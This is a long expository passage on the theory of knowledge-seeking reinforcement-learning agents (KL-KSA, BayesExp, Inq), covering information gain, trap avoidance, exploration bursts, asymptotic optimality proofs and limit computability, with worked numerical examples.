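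Whether this is a defect depends on what one expects from the measure. The theorems about KL-KSA still hold, since they cover any countable class and prior, though some proofs require finite entropy. But *AIXIjs* notes that knowledge is objective only up to the choice of model class and prior, and the lever shows that this choice can make two agents disagree about which experiment is worth doing even when they have identical expectations about every experiment.

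A defender of KL-KSA can reply that an agent can't ignore noise without some dependence of this kind. Before the first pull, the agent gives red and green a probability of one half each. It also needs its weights over environments to decide whether the result would teach it something or only reflect chance.

One could instead measure how much a percept changes the mixture's predictions about later percepts. The first pull of the lever would then be worth 1 bit under every description, and a throw of the die would be worth nothing. But this measure can reward noise. An agent could throw dice, have a machine record the results, and count each recorded throw as knowledge because it helps predict what the agent would later read in the record. KL-KSA gains nothing from this when it has a single environment for the die and the recorder.

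The harm a strange description can do is also limited. We could turn the first thousand tosses of a coin into 1,000 bits of knowledge by listing $2^{1000}$ environments, one for each possible sequence of results. We could not do this for an infinite sequence of tosses, because the coin gives every particular infinite sequence probability 0, while a countable mixture of fixed sequences must give at least one of them a positive probability. The universal class also prevents us from completely making the opposite error, which is to treat a discoverable fact as pure chance. The always-red and always-green environments both have positive weight in that class, so KL-KSA always expects to learn at least a little from pulling the lever.

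## What the information-seeking agent learns and what it avoids

KL-KSA always follows the plan with the highest expected information gain. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a report on a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar (Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013), Orseau explains that AIXI leaves parts of its environment unexplored, and that he wanted a Bayesian agent that explores all of it optimally. Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. These two properties are in tension, because entering a trap may be the only way to learn what it contains.

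### The policy

Leike writes the information-seeking value of a policy $\pi$, counted up to some last step $m$, as

$$V^{\pi,m}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^{\pi},\xi^{\pi}\mid h_{<t})$$

Here $\nu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ are the probabilities that environment $\nu$ and the mixture assign to whole histories when $\pi$ chooses the actions, and $\mathrm{KL}_m$ compares them from the present up to step $m$. The value also equals the sum of the gains the agent expects at each step of the plan. KL-KSA follows a policy that maximizes this value, breaking ties arbitrarily.

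With a finite horizon and finitely many actions and percepts, such a policy always exists, because the agent has only finitely many plans to compare. With two actions, two percepts and three steps, a deterministic plan specifies seven actions: one at the start, one for each possible first percept and one for each possible pair of percepts. This gives $2^7 = 128$ plans, and at least one is best.

With an infinite horizon, a prior of finite entropy keeps the value finite but does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose the agent can run a test only once, and after $n$ steps of waiting the test reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $1 - 1/n$. If the prior gives both answers equal weight, running the test after $n$ steps yields $1 - 1/n$ bits in expectation. Waiting one more step always increases this value, but an agent that waits forever learns nothing.

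Discounting solves this problem. If a gain $n$ steps away counts only $0.9^n$ as much as a gain now, the best plan is to wait four steps, which is worth about 0.49 bits. Discounting also keeps the value finite whatever the prior. When there are eight possible percepts, each can carry at most 3 bits, so with this discount no plan can be worth more than 30 bits.

A third possibility is a finite horizon that moves with the agent. Leike and Hutter allow this by letting the last step $m$ depend on the current step. But an agent that always looks ten steps ahead and makes a new plan at every step may put off an experiment forever. If an experiment is worth 1 bit whenever the agent runs it, running it now and running it nine steps from now have the same value. The agent may choose the later step, and at the next step it faces the same choice. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$, running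 the experiment now is worth 1 bit and running it at the next step is worth 0.9 bits, so the agent runs it now. The examples below use this discount unless they give another.

### Predicting the results of actions not taken

Any Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy, but not necessarily the results of available actions it does not take, which Leike calls "counterfactual" actions. The reward-seeking agent that always chose *stay* over *try* never ran the experiment available to it at every step, which had an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits.

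KL-KSA cannot leave such an experiment undone forever. With geometric discounting, the proof is short. Let $V^*_t$ be the discounted information gain that the agent expects from its best plan at step $t$.

The first step uses the limit on total learning. On average, the gains along the agent's history add up to no more than the entropy of its prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The expected gain at step $k$ counts fully towards $V^*_k$, by a factor of $\gamma$ towards $V^*_{k-1}$, by $\gamma^2$ towards $V^*_{k-2}$, and so on. Its contributions therefore add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the gain itself, which gives

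$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} V^*_t\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{1-\gamma}$$

With 1,024 equally likely environments, the right side is 100 bits. Non-negative numbers with a finite sum must tend to 0, so $V^*_t$ tends to 0 with probability 1 when histories are drawn from the mixture. The same holds in the true environment, because any event with probability 0 under the mixture also has probability 0 in the true environment.

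The second step turns to the policies that the agent is not following. Take any policy $\pi'$ and look $n$ steps ahead. Its information-seeking value cannot exceed $V^*_t$, since that is the value of the best plan. But its value is also at least the part contributed by the true environment, so

$$\gamma^{\,n-1}\, w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}_{t+n-1}(\mu^{\pi'},\xi^{\pi'}\mid h_{<t}) \;\le\; V^*_t$$

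The right side tends to 0, while the factor $\gamma^{n-1}$ is fixed and the weight of the true environment converges to a positive number with probability 1. The chance that this weight ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. The divergence therefore tends to 0 uniformly over all policies $\pi'$.

For example, suppose the best plan is worth only 0.001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 0.5. Then, for any policy over the next five steps, the true probabilities diverge from the mixture's by at most about 0.003 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the agent's estimate of any event's probability in those five steps is within about 3.3 percentage points of the true value.

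Rewards depend on percepts, so the agent also learns how much reward each policy would earn over those steps. Reward is not part of its objective, but another agent with the same data could use this knowledge.

The theorem also covers the cases where AIXI fails. Suppose a lever does nothing until the agent has held it for a thousand steps. At first, holding it has almost no value to KL-KSA, because the discount factor for information gained a thousand steps later is about $10^{-46}$. But that factor is positive and stays constant, while the value of everything else shrinks. The agent will therefore eventually hold the lever for a thousand steps, unless it learns what would happen some other way.

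A dogmatic prior likewise delays KL-KSA but does not stop it. While the agent follows the policy that the prior favours, its uncertainty about what would happen if it deviated stays the same, and so does the information it could gain by deviating. Once the other available experiments offer less information, the agent deviates and learns what happens.

The limit on total learning requires a prior with finite entropy, but the simplicity prior's entropy is infinite. The theorem still holds if the set of percepts is finite. One can prove this by separating a finite group of environments with nearly all the weight from the rest of the class. The total information about which group contains the true environment, and about the members of the finite group, is bounded as before. At each step, the remaining environments add at most their total weight times the maximum information one percept can carry.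 Enlarging the finite group makes this contribution arbitrarily small, so $V^*_t$ still tends to 0.

The guarantee is weak in two respects. It holds for any fixed number of steps ahead but not for the whole future at once, so there may always be a longer experiment whose result the agent cannot predict. It also sets only a loose limit on how long learning takes. The 100 bits in the example are an average over the mixture. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the same argument gives a limit of 102,400 bits, which would allow about a million steps at which the best plan is still worth 0.1 bits or more.

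### Why a known trap has no value

A trap is a situation that the agent can enter but never leave, and in which its actions no longer make a difference. Suppose the agent knows that a pit contains only darkness. Every environment it considers possible then predicts the same percepts from the bottom of the pit, so every divergence in the formula for its value is 0. The agent therefore gains no value by jumping in, but it does by staying outside if it can still learn something there.

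KL-KSA treats a noisy pit the same as a dark one. If a screen at the bottom would show random static in all the environments, the agent expects to learn nothing from it. Shannon-KSA doesn't distinguish noise from information, so it would be strongly attracted to the same pit, which would supply fresh entropy at every step forever.

Avoiding traps also depends on the agent wanting to learn, not merely to predict well. Orseau told Muehlhauser that one can misread knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap where its observations are the same whatever it does, because its predictions would then be perfect.

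The two goals conflict directly in the lamp example. With equal weights on the bright and dim environments, an agent that wants to avoid surprise expects 1 bit of surprise from its first press of the button. Because the lamp is noisy, the agent also expects at least 0.469 bits from every later press. It expects no surprise in the dark pit, so it jumps in.

Penalizing the predictor for noise that nobody could predict may seem unfair, so we can instead penalize it only for the extra surprise caused by not knowing the true environment. The expected penalty for the first press is then 0.531 bits, exactly the information gain that KL-KSA expects from the same press. Both quantities are the average divergence of the environments' predictions from the mixture's. Because the predictor minimizes this quantity and KL-KSA maximizes it, the pit is the predictor's best option and KL-KSA's worst.

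### Traps the agent is unsure about

A trap has value to the agent if the agent does not already know what is inside. Suppose the floor of the pit is red or green with equal probability, and the agent will see the colour as it lands but only darkness afterwards. Jumping is then worth 1 bit. If the agent can instead learn $g$ bits outside and jump at the next step, that plan is worth $g + 0.9$ bits, since the bit from jumping is discounted by a factor of 0.9. The agent therefore waits as long as $g$ exceeds 0.1.

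The agent therefore leaves the pit until late, but it does eventually jump in. If it never did, its best plan would always be worth at least 1 bit, whereas the proof shows that this value tends to 0. Once further discoveries outside fall below 0.1 bits per step and will not rise again, the agent gives them up for the 1 bit it gains by seeing the floor. A more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.99$, waits until they fall below 0.01 bits. If the agent could shine a torch into the pit, it would do that instead, since it would gain the same bit and could continue exploring.

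The theorem on untaken actions limits how far the agent can avoid traps. The agent can stay out of a trap that it can understand from outside. If it can learn what a trap contains only by entering, and its doubt does not fade, it eventually enters. In the class of all computable environments, some doubt always remains, because the class includes worlds where the trap has a hidden exit. Evidence from outside, such as experience with similar traps, may reduce this doubt fast enough to keep the agent out, but the agent's goal does not guarantee that it will find such evidence.

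The agent will also take a large risk of being trapped if the alternative is informative enough. Suppose a lever either opens a library, from which the agent would learn 3 bits at every step for a hundred steps, or drops it into a dark pit, where it would never learn anything again. The agent assigns the pit a 95% probability. The 5% chance of the library is worth about 1.35 bits after discounting, and finding out which it is adds 0.29 bits, for a total of about 1.64 bits. The lamp is the only other thing to investigate. Delaying the lever by a step reduces its expected value by about 0.16 bits, so the agent presses the lamp's button as long as a press is expected to yield more than that. The first press is expected to yield 0.531 bits and the second 0.211. Once one result has occurred two more times than the other, another press is expected to yield only 0.030 bits, and the agent pulls the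 lever.

### A trap the agent has no reason to suspect

Now suppose that the agent gives the pit a weight of only 1%, but the lever actually leads to it. The library makes pulling the lever worth about 27 bits, so delaying by even one step would lose 2.7 bits. The agent pulls the lever immediately, without touching the lamp first, and the screen goes dark.

The agent has just gained about 6.6 bits by the KL measure, since it has moved all its weight to a possibility it had given a probability of one in a hundred. It learns nothing more after this, so it gives the bright lamp and the dim lamp a weight of 0.5 each forever.

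This does not contradict the theorem. Inside the pit, the agent correctly predicts that it will see darkness whatever it does, and no policy can bring it any information. It has learned the true environment in Orseau and colleagues' sense, but it cannot tell whether it is in the world with the bright lamp or the one with the dim lamp, because both now produce the same observations.

Pulling the lever was hardly a mistake in the agent's reasoning. Given its weights, pulling was the best way to learn, and it would have worked in 99 cases out of 100. But the example shows that the agent can expect to avoid traps and still fall into one. An agent cannot avoid a danger it has no information about, and KL-KSA has a strong incentive to go where it has no information.

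### Two doors that each close the other

An agent can miss part of the world even when it encounters no traps and knows exactly what it is choosing. Suppose it faces two doors, and opening either one permanently locks the other. If it opens the left door, it immediately sees one of four equally likely symbols, which provides 2 bits of information. If it opens the right door, it enters a corridor and, ten steps after opening the door, sees one of eight equally likely symbols, which provides 3 bits.

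With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right door is worth $0.9^{10} \times 3$, or about 1.05 bits, so the agent opens the left one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right door is worth about 2.71 bits, and the agent opens it instead. Suppose the agent opens the left door. It began with 32 equally likely environments, one for each pair of symbols, and 8 remain after it sees the left symbol. The true environment's weight rises from 1/32 to 1/8 and stays there, so 3 of the original 5 bits of uncertainty are never resolved.

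The theorem also holds in this example. It compares the true environment with the mixture given the history so far, so the untaken actions it covers are those still available to the agent after that history. It does not cover what would have happened if the agent had opened the other door, and the agent's predictions about that are no better than they were at the start.

With probability 1, the agent's predictions for any fixed number of steps ahead converge to the true probabilities, for every policy it could follow from its current situation. This is much more than AIXI achieves, because AIXI can remain wrong about an action it could take at any moment. Still, saying that the agent "learns the true environment" overstates the result, since a large part of the environment may no longer be within reach.

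No agent could have seen both symbols, so missing one is not a flaw in KL-KSA. An agent may still have good reason to predict the symbol in the locked room. If nearly all the weight lies on environments in which one rule determines both symbols, the agent can infer from the left symbol what the right one probably is. The simplicity prior favours such shared rules because a single rule for two rooms usually takes a shorter program than two separate ones. But the agent can never check this prediction, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is correct.

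### Moving between sources of information

Orseau and colleagues also report that KL-KSA behaved as they expected in a variety of toy experiments. In the 2013 interview, Orseau said that "it seems" the agent would not concentrate on one source of information for too long, and might explore the rest of its environment before coming back. Orseau's summary was that KL-KSA "is not a monomaniac agent", unlike the 2011 agent, which could get stuck on noise.

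An example with two lamps shows why an agent would move around in this way. Each lamp is bright or dim, independently of the other, and the agent looks one step ahead. At first, pressing either button has an expected information gain of 0.531 bits, so the agent presses one, say the first. Suppose that lamp lights. The expected gain from pressing the same button again is now only 0.211 bits, so the agent tries the second lamp, which also lights. It returns to the first lamp, which lights again, and the expected gain there falls to 0.030 bits. The agent goes back to the second lamp, which stays dark this time. The evidence about the second lamp is now evenly balanced again, so the expected gain from another press returns to 0.531 bits and the agent stays with that lamp.

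The agent moves on because most sources become less informative as it studies them, not because its utility rewards variety. It returns to an old source when a surprise makes that source informative again. If a source stays informative for a long time, the agent will keep studying it for that long. In the library with 3 bits at every step, for example, KL-KSA would read for a hundred steps without a break.

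Orseau also thought that the new agent would behave better than the 2011 agent in deterministic environments. This cannot be true of Shannon-KSA if both agents discount in the same way, because it then has the same preferences as KL-KSA. It could be true of Square-KSA, which may run its experiments in a different order.

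## BayesExp: bursts of exploration added to a reward-maximizing agent

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in *Theory of general reinforcement learning* (2013), combines AIXI's pursuit of reward with KL-KSA's thorough exploration. AIXI can stop exploring too soon, and KL-KSA collects reward only by accident. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but it switches to KL-KSA's policy for a limited time whenever it can expect to learn enough. This makes it weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not.

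### The algorithm

BayesExp has a schedule of positive thresholds $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$ that never rise and tend to 0. Leike gives the algorithm as a loop, which at step $t$ runs as follows:

1. Compute $V^*_{\mathrm{IG}}$, the largest information gain that any policy can expect over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
2. If it exceeds $\varepsilon_t$ bits, follow the information-seeking policy for all of those $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. This is a burst of exploration.
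3. Otherwise, take one step of the policy that maximizes expected reward under the mixture.

The threshold $\varepsilon_t$ is both the amount of information gain that justifies a burst and the fraction of the discounted future that the agent leaves out when it sets the burst's length. As $\varepsilon_t$ falls, smaller gains trigger bursts and each burst lasts longer. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, a burst lasts 459 steps at $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$ and 917 steps at $\varepsilon_t = 0.0001$.

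In the earlier example, an agent chooses between *stay*, which gives a reward of 0.5, and *try*, which has a 1% chance of giving a reward of 1 forever. The expected information gain from trying once is about 0.081 bits. With the schedule $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the threshold drops below this value at step 154, when BayesExp tries. AIXI with $\gamma = 0.9$ never tries, and KL-KSA tries immediately. If the chance were one in a billion, BayesExp would wait about $10^{15}$ steps before trying.

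The burst eventually comes. The agent learns nothing by staying, so the value of the experiment remains the same while the threshold keeps falling. If the threshold were fixed at 0.1 bits, the agent would stay forever.

### Why a burst lasts a whole horizon

*AIXIjs* contrasts BayesExp with "ugly heuristics" such as epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability at each step. Random actions are a poor way to find anything that requires a sequence of correct moves.

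Suppose the agent is in a lobby, where it gets a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays. A corridor leads to a door, and to reach it the agent must choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row. Any wrong move puts it back in the lobby. The corridor gives no reward, but if the door is unlocked, the room behind it gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The agent knows the correct moves and is unsure only whether the door is locked, which it thinks is probable.

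An epsilon-greedy agent always prefers to return to the lobby, so it makes each of the ten correct moves only by chance. If it acts randomly one time in ten, each correct move has probability 0.05, and an attempt succeeds with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about $10^{-13}$. The agent also has to explore less and less for its losses to vanish. If it acts randomly with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, its chances of success over an infinite lifetime add up to less than one in a billion, so it will almost certainly never see the door.

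A burst of ten random actions has a better chance of reaching the end of the corridor, 1 in 1,024. But the chance halves with every extra move, and for a corridor of fifty moves it is about 1 in $10^{15}$. KL-KSA makes the ten moves on its first attempt because it computes what it would learn at the end of them.

The agent must also look far enough ahead. No percept before the tenth move depends on the door, so an agent that looked only nine steps ahead would expect to learn nothing and would not start a burst. Looking one effective horizon ahead is enough, because everything beyond it can change the value of a policy by at most $\varepsilon_t$, but a shorter lookahead may not be enough. Leike gives an example in which the path to a better reward is exactly one effective horizon long and may become passable at any step. An agent that stops exploring for whole horizons will miss the change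 if it comes late.

Committing to the whole burst also keeps the agent from putting off an experiment forever, because it must run the experiment before the burst's fixed end. Each burst therefore delivers, on average, the full gain that triggered it, and the proof depends on this.

### Near-optimal behaviour between bursts

Leike and Hutter outline Lattimore's proof of weak asymptotic optimality in three parts. The first shows that the reward-maximizing policy is nearly optimal at every step where the agent does not explore.

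At such a step, the test has just shown that every policy's expected information gain within the horizon is at most $\varepsilon_t$ bits. As in the proof for KL-KSA, the true probabilities therefore diverge from the mixture's by at most $\varepsilon_t/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$ bits under every policy, and with probability 1 this bound tends to 0 as $\varepsilon_t$ does. The mixture's predictions are then almost correct for every policy, including those the agent has never followed.

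Let $\delta_t$ be the largest difference between the value of any policy under the mixture and its true value. Write $\pi^*_\mu$ for the policy that is best in the true environment and $\pi^*_\xi$ for the one that is best under the mixture. Then

$$V^{*}_{\mu} \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\xi} + \delta_t \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\xi} + \delta_t \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\mu} + 2\delta_t$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\xi$ is at least as good as any other policy under the mixture. The reward-maximizing policy's shortfall is therefore at most $2\delta_t$. If the threshold is 0.0001 and the true environment has weight 0.5, the shortfall is at most about 0.017 by Pinsker's inequality, on a scale where the best possible value is 1.

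AIXI lacks the first of these inequalities, because its estimate for $\pi^*_\mu$ may remain far too low.

### Counting the bursts

The second part of the proof shows that bursts take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. As *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains, a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. Each burst that starts at step $t$ has an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$, and the expected gains of all bursts together cannot exceed the entropy of the prior:

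$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big(\sum_{\text{bursts}} \varepsilon_t\Big) \;\le\; \mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

Suppose the entropy is 10 bits. While the threshold is 0.01 or higher, the agent can start at most $10/0.01 = 1{,}000$ bursts on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these bursts take up at most 459,000 steps.

This is an average under the mixture, but the agent acts in only one environment. Suppose the 10 bits come from 1,024 equally likely environments. The mixture's average is then the mean of the 1,024 environments' averages. If 1,023 of these were 0, the last could be as high as 1,024,000 bursts without raising the mean above 1,000, and it might belong to the true environment. In general, the mixture gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, so a count that averages at most 1,000 under the mixture averages at most $1{,}000/w(\mu)$ in the true environment. This is a worst-case bound,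 and the actual number may be far smaller.

The bound is finite in either case, so with probability 1 the thresholds of all the bursts add up to some finite number $C$. Every burst up to step $t$ started at a threshold of at least $\varepsilon_t$, so there have been at most $C/\varepsilon_t$ of them. If the horizon does not shrink with age, none of them lasted longer than $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. The share of time spent exploring is therefore at most

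$$\frac{C\,H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t}$$

The third part of the proof combines the other two. The agent's value at a step depends on what it will do later, so it can be low at a step without exploration if a burst is about to start. This affects roughly one horizon of steps before each burst, and the share of those steps tends to 0 for the same reason that the share of exploration steps does. At all the remaining steps the shortfall tends to 0, so its average over time does too.

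The count requires a prior with finite entropy, such as the steeper simplicity prior that Cohen and colleagues use.

### How fast the threshold may fall

Leike's version of the theorem has two conditions. For each $\varepsilon$, the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ must not shrink as $t$ grows, and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ must grow more slowly than $t$:

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t} \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

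This is the ratio in the bound above. *AIXIjs* states the theorem with no condition on how fast the threshold falls, but some condition is necessary. If the threshold fell fast enough to always stay below the information still available, every test would trigger a burst, and BayesExp would behave exactly like KL-KSA and never try to collect reward.

The schedule $1/\sqrt{t}$ meets the condition under geometric discounting. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prior with 10 bits of entropy. Its last column is an upper bound under the mixture.

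| Age $t$ | Threshold (bits) | Length of a burst (steps) | Greatest expected share of time exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{8}$ | 0.0001 | 917 | 92% |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.00001 | 1,146 | 11% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.000001 | 1,375 | 1.4% |
| $10^{14}$ | 0.0000001 | 1,604 | 0.16% |

If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the bounds are 1,024 times as high, and the guarantee falls to about 2% only at age $10^{18}$. The theorem is asymptotic, so it offers little reassurance about any lifetime a real machine could have.

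Lowering the exploration threshold more slowly reduces exploration but leaves the agent less accurate between bursts. At age $10^{12}$, the schedule $t^{-1/4}$ gives a threshold of 0.001 and limits exploration to 0.0007% of the time. With a weight of 0.5 on the true environment, the shortfall between bursts is guaranteed to be at most 0.055, compared with 0.0017 for the schedule $1/\sqrt{t}$. The theorem holds for both schedules and provides no basis for choosing between them.

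The right schedule also depends on the discount function. With $\gamma_k = e^{-\sqrt{k}}$, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so the schedule $1/\sqrt{t}$ decreases too fast, but $t^{-1/4}$ still works. Leike notes that a suitable schedule exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than $t$ for every $\varepsilon$. Under the discount function $1/(k(k+1))$, a single burst at a threshold of 0.01 can last 99 times as long as the agent has been running. No schedule works for this discount function, and no deterministic agent is weakly optimal under it.

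### Why BayesExp is not strongly optimal

In a variant of the earlier corridor with ten moves, the door may unlock at some unknown step and then stay unlocked. The agent gives weight 1/2 to the door never unlocking and weight $\frac{1}{2k(k+1)}$ to it unlocking at step $k$. In fact the door never unlocks, so the optimal policy is to stay in the lobby, which is worth 0.5.

Suppose the agent found the door locked at step 1,000 and now gives about a 0.1% chance to it unlocking later. With the threshold schedule $1/\sqrt{t}$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent doesn't start a burst to check again until about step 9,300. If the door is still locked, the next burst starts at about step 460,000. The gaps keep growing, but the bursts never end, because the agent always gives some probability to the door unlocking later, and the threshold eventually falls below the information it expects to gain from a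 check.

Each time the agent enters the corridor, it gives up ten steps of reward. Its value then is at most $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.452$, so its shortfall is at least about 0.048. The strong criterion requires the shortfall to tend to 0, which is impossible because the agent enters the corridor infinitely often. The agent still satisfies the weak criterion, because it enters so rarely that the average shortfall tends to 0.

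The actual loss may be much greater than 0.048. The burst at step 9,300 lasts about 455 steps, but the agent needs only ten of them to check the door. KL-KSA ignores reward and breaks ties arbitrarily, so it may spend the other 445 steps where it earns nothing, which would make the shortfall at the start of the burst almost 0.5. A designer could avoid much of this loss by breaking ties in favour of reward, but the agent would still lose 0.048 each time it spent ten steps in the corridor.

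Inq, which decides at random when to explore, avoids this problem. No deterministic agent can do so in the class of all computable environments. Thompson sampling, which draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one, has a weaker guarantee than Inq.

### Counting mistakes in a finite class

The theorem for BayesExp does not bound the number of mistakes the agent makes. Lattimore and Hutter (2014) obtained such a bound in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, but for a different version of the algorithm, which works for a finite class of $K$ environments and geometric discounting. This version has a fixed threshold and does not use information gain.

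At each step outside a burst, this version considers the best policy for each environment it has not yet ruled out, along with the best policy for the mixture. For each policy, it computes the total variation distance between every remaining environment's predictions over the next $d$ steps and the mixture's, where $d$ is an effective horizon. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the largest distance is above the threshold, the agent follows the corresponding policy for $d$ steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the best policy for the mixture.

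The agent also keeps a running total of squared distances for each environment and discards any environment whose total grows too large. The true environment's total stays small with high probability, because the mixture learns to predict what the agent sees. Every burst adds at least the square of the threshold to some environment's total, so the number of bursts is bounded on every history, not just on average.

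The 2014 agent wastes less effort than the 2013 version on facts that have no bearing on reward. Suppose a library holds a lot of information but no reward, and going there is not the best policy in any environment the agent considers plausible. The 2013 agent reads there as long as it expects to gain more information than the threshold. The 2014 agent has no reason to go, because it examines only policies that might be optimal. It can still react to irrelevant details it would see while following one of those policies, since the distance covers observations as well as rewards.

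With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal is at most

$$\frac{416\,K\,d}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{4K}{\delta^2}$$

Values here are not divided by the remaining discounted weight, so they can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$. With ten environments, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the highest possible value), the bound is roughly 160 million steps. Lattimore and Hutter also constructed classes in which every algorithm makes as many mistakes as the bound allows, up to a logarithmic factor, so nobody can improve the general bound by much.

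The agent can do far better when the environments are easy to tell apart, because it discards wrong environments as soon as it has enough evidence against them. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for a choice among $K$ slot machines where only the next reward counts. In each environment, a different machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the others do so with a probability lower by some gap. With ten machines, a gap of 0.2, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the general bound is about 14 million steps, while the bound for this special case is about 6,200.

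These bounds increase with $K$, and Lattimore and Hutter note that no uniform bound of this kind is possible for countably infinite classes. For the class of all computable environments, the available guarantee is still the 2013 theorem about the limit.

### What an unending computation can approximate

No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, so BayesExp cannot be computable for that class. Leike and Hutter asked how closely a computation could approximate it.

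A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce an endless sequence of estimates that converges to it. For example, whether a given program ever halts is limit computable, because we can run it and answer "no" until it halts and "yes" from then on. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "no" we cannot tell whether it will change. Leike and Hutter compare such a computation to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. Even with unlimited time, an ordinary computer cannot produce estimates that converge to quantities beyond this level.

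The mixture's predictions are limit computable because a program can run the programs for all environments in parallel and improve its estimates each time one of them produces more output. The program can use these estimates to calculate the expected entropy or information gain of every plan up to a finite horizon, and those results also converge.

Choosing the best action is harder, because two actions may have equal value, and their estimates can then overtake each other forever without the choice settling. The program can avoid this by changing its choice only when another action appears better by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.01. Once all estimates are within 0.005 of the true values, every change is a real improvement, so with finitely many actions the changes must stop. The final choice is within 0.02 of the best. This is why the limit-computable policies that Leike and Hutter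 found for entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are only nearly optimal. For exactly optimal policies, their method needs a computer that can also consult an oracle for the halting problem.

Lattimore's BayesExp uses exactly optimal policies, so Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable, though they left the question open. They modified it to use a reward-seeking policy within $2^{-t}$ of optimal and an information-seeking policy within $\varepsilon_t/2$ of optimal. The loss from the first change tends to 0 as the agent ages. With the second change, each burst has an expected information gain of more than $\varepsilon_t/2$ instead of $\varepsilon_t$, which at most doubles the number of bursts. In the example with 10 bits and a threshold of 0.01, the limit rises from 1,000 to 2,000. The share of time spent exploring still tends to 0, so the modified agent is weakly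 asymptotically optimal. It is also limit computable if the schedule of thresholds is computable and meets the same condition as before.

Leike and Hutter define their agent with the simplicity prior. The counting argument does not cover this prior because its entropy is infinite. A program can approximate the steeper prior in the same way, so a limit-computable agent with this guarantee still exists.

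The result does not provide a program that could control a robot, because a robot must act at each step on its current estimate, after a finite amount of computation. The guarantee applies only to the choice on which the computation finally settles, and the robot cannot detect whether it has settled yet.

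## The inquisitive agent and the proof of strong asymptotic optimality

BayesExp satisfies the weak criterion but not the strong one, because it loses a noticeable amount of reward in each burst of exploration and the bursts never end. Before 2019, nobody knew whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues proved that one can, provided the agent's horizon is bounded. They named their agent Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At each step, Inq randomly chooses between the action that maximizes expected reward under the mixture, as AIXI would, and an exploratory action. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

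The nearest earlier result concerned Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws an environment and acts for one horizon as if it were the true one. Leike proved that its expected shortfall tends to 0 under every discount function. The strong criterion requires more, because the shortfall itself must tend to 0 with probability 1. Suppose an agent's shortfall at step $t$ is 1/2 with probability $1/t$, independently of other steps, and 0 otherwise. The expected shortfall is $1/(2t)$, which tends to 0. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the shortfall is 1/2 infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, though Leike left that question open.

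### Why exploration must be random

Lattimore and Hutter's example shows that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. The agent chooses between *up*, which gives a reward of 1/2, and *down*, which gives 0. If the policy keeps making long runs of *down*, its value repeatedly falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. If it stops making them, it misses the reward of 1 that a later run may unlock. An environment with such a reward is computable because a program can contain the fixed step at which the runs stop.

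A policy that explores at random may never stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, even though the probability tends to 0. Strong asymptotic optimality allows this because a policy's value is an average over its own future random choices as well as over percepts, so a small chance of a low-reward exploratory run lowers the value only slightly.

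A probability of $1/t$ is still too low to keep producing long runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a run of three presses of *down* is long enough for the argument above, because it takes up 27% of the remaining discounted weight. If the agent independently presses *down* with probability $1/t$ at each step, the expected number of such runs after step 1,000 is about 0.0000005. A probability of $1/\ln t$ falls slowly enough for the agent to make infinitely many of them.

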